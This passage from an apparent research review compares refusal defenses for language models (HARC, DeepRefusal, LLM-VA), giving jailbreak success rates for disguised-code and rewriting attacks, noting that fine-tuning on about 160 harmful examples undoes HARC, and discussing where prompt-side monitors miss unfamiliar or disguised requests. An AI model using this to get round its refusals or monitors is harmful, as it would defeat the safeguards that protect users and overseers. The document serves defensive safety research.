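The coding attack accounts for most of what remains. On the smaller Llama, HARC lowered the attack's score only from 0.350 to 0.290. Chua and colleagues explain this by arguing that the loss gives almost no training signal when an activation is at right angles to both directions. But their formula implies the opposite, because the gradient of a cosine has length √(1 − cos²)/‖h‖, which is greatest at a right angle. A likelier explanation is that the training data contained none of the attack prompts, and what the model learned from other harmful requests may carry over only to prompts with similar activations.

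DeepRefusal did much better against the same kind of attack on Llama-3-8B, cutting its success rate from 87.1% to 0.2%, but on Mistral the rate fell only from 86.5% to 73.5%. The Llama result suggests that a model can learn to refuse such prompts even if they barely register along HARC's two directions. It could also mean that the model refuses anything in that format, which could be tested with harmless requests disguised in the same way.

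HARC gives little protection once an attacker has the weights. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama to its original behaviour, whereas circuit breakers took about 400 to undo. Chua and colleagues attribute this to how narrowly HARC changes the model, which also helps preserve the model's abilities.

The HARC evaluation included no adaptive attack. Its test prompts came from collections that earlier researchers had released, whereas Coalson and Hong reran the rewriting attack against every defended model. HARC's score of 0.060 on rewritten requests may therefore be too optimistic.

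### An active refusal direction without a refusal

Rewritten requests complicate the use of these directions as measurements. On Llama, these requests left the refusal direction active, but the model still answered. Yu and colleagues tested the same attack, as did Coalson and Hong, and both groups instead found that it weakened the refusal direction.

Both findings can be true. Suppose harmless requests score 0 along the refusal direction, plain harmful ones score 10, and the model refuses above 7. A rewritten harmful request that scores 5 activates the direction more than a harmless request does, but less than a plain harmful one, and the model does not refuse it. The studies also used different models, and Coalson and Hong averaged over all layers while Chua and colleagues plotted one late layer.

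The answer-side results are harder to explain this way, because successful attacks scored high on refusal while the model was writing harmful text. Chua and colleagues say the signal came too late to change the answer. The signal may also reflect something that often accompanies refusals but does not produce them, such as a warning.

Reblitz-Richardson found that, at the token position that determines whether OLMo-3 refuses, directions known to carry moral content overlapped with the model's moral subspace by less than 0.557, a level unrelated directions could reach by chance. A low overlap there therefore couldn't show that moral content was missing. The test compared directions with each other, not activations with a direction, but it is another reason for caution because a projection at this position may mean little.

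So a projection can't substitute for r. A tester has to count the model's refusals, then change the direction to see whether it caused them. Yu and colleagues did this for their attacks in their reset experiment. Repeating the experiment on the rewritten requests that Llama-3.1 did not refuse would show whether the refusal signal was too weak or something later overrode it.

### Whether separate parts are a weakness

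Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VA*, make the strongest case for joining the parts. In 12 models, they found that the direction for answering was nearly at right angles to the direction for judging a request safe. They blame this for both jailbreaks and over-refusal, and edit the weights so that at selected layers:

new answer score = k · old safety score

The constant k adjusts for the different spread of the two scores. If k is 1 and a harmful request scores 2 for answering and −3 for safety, its answer score becomes −3. Unlike HARC's loss, this method makes one signal depend on the other. The method beat AlphaSteer, the best alternative tested, by about 11% on a combined measure of both errors, but reduced general ability by about 4%. The tests used requests that the original models had handled wrongly, so the result is weaker evidence about requests they already handled well.

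The diagnosis is weaker than the repair, because directions at right angles can still carry signals that always agree. For example, if every harmful request scores (−1, −1) on two perpendicular axes and every harmless one scores (1, 1), either score predicts the other perfectly. The angle between the directions doesn't measure whether recognition reliably leads to refusal, which is what matters.

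There is better evidence that the link between recognizing harm and refusing is fragile. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with tools keep much of their information about harm but turn it into refusals less robustly, and that much of the change appears before anyone asks them to use a tool. In the multilingual model, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10 made refusal words more likely over the next layers, but the effect disappeared by the output.

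Tying refusal to recognition has its own drawbacks. Once the answer depends on the safety score, every mistake in that score becomes a mistake in the answer. It is also harder to tell whether a model no longer recognizes harm or still recognizes it but doesn't act on it, two failures that need opposite remedies (*Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, 2026). If training makes the harmfulness and refusal directions more similar, projections will distinguish these failures less well. The harmfulness signal that outlasted refusal in Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models might not survive in a model where harmfulness and refusal share a direction, and a monitor that relied on it would then fail along with the refusals.

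For a model behind a company's interface, it is better to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal inside the model and keep a detector outside it. Kwon notes that a monitor reading only the prompt is immune to attacks on the answer, because the prompt's activations are already fixed. It can have its own threshold and tests, but it needs training on varied prompts because Kwon's probe gave harmful requests an average score of 0.97 in familiar wording and only 0.49 in unfamiliar wording. For requests disguised as code, the outside detector should also read something other than HARC's prompt directions, which barely respond to such requests.
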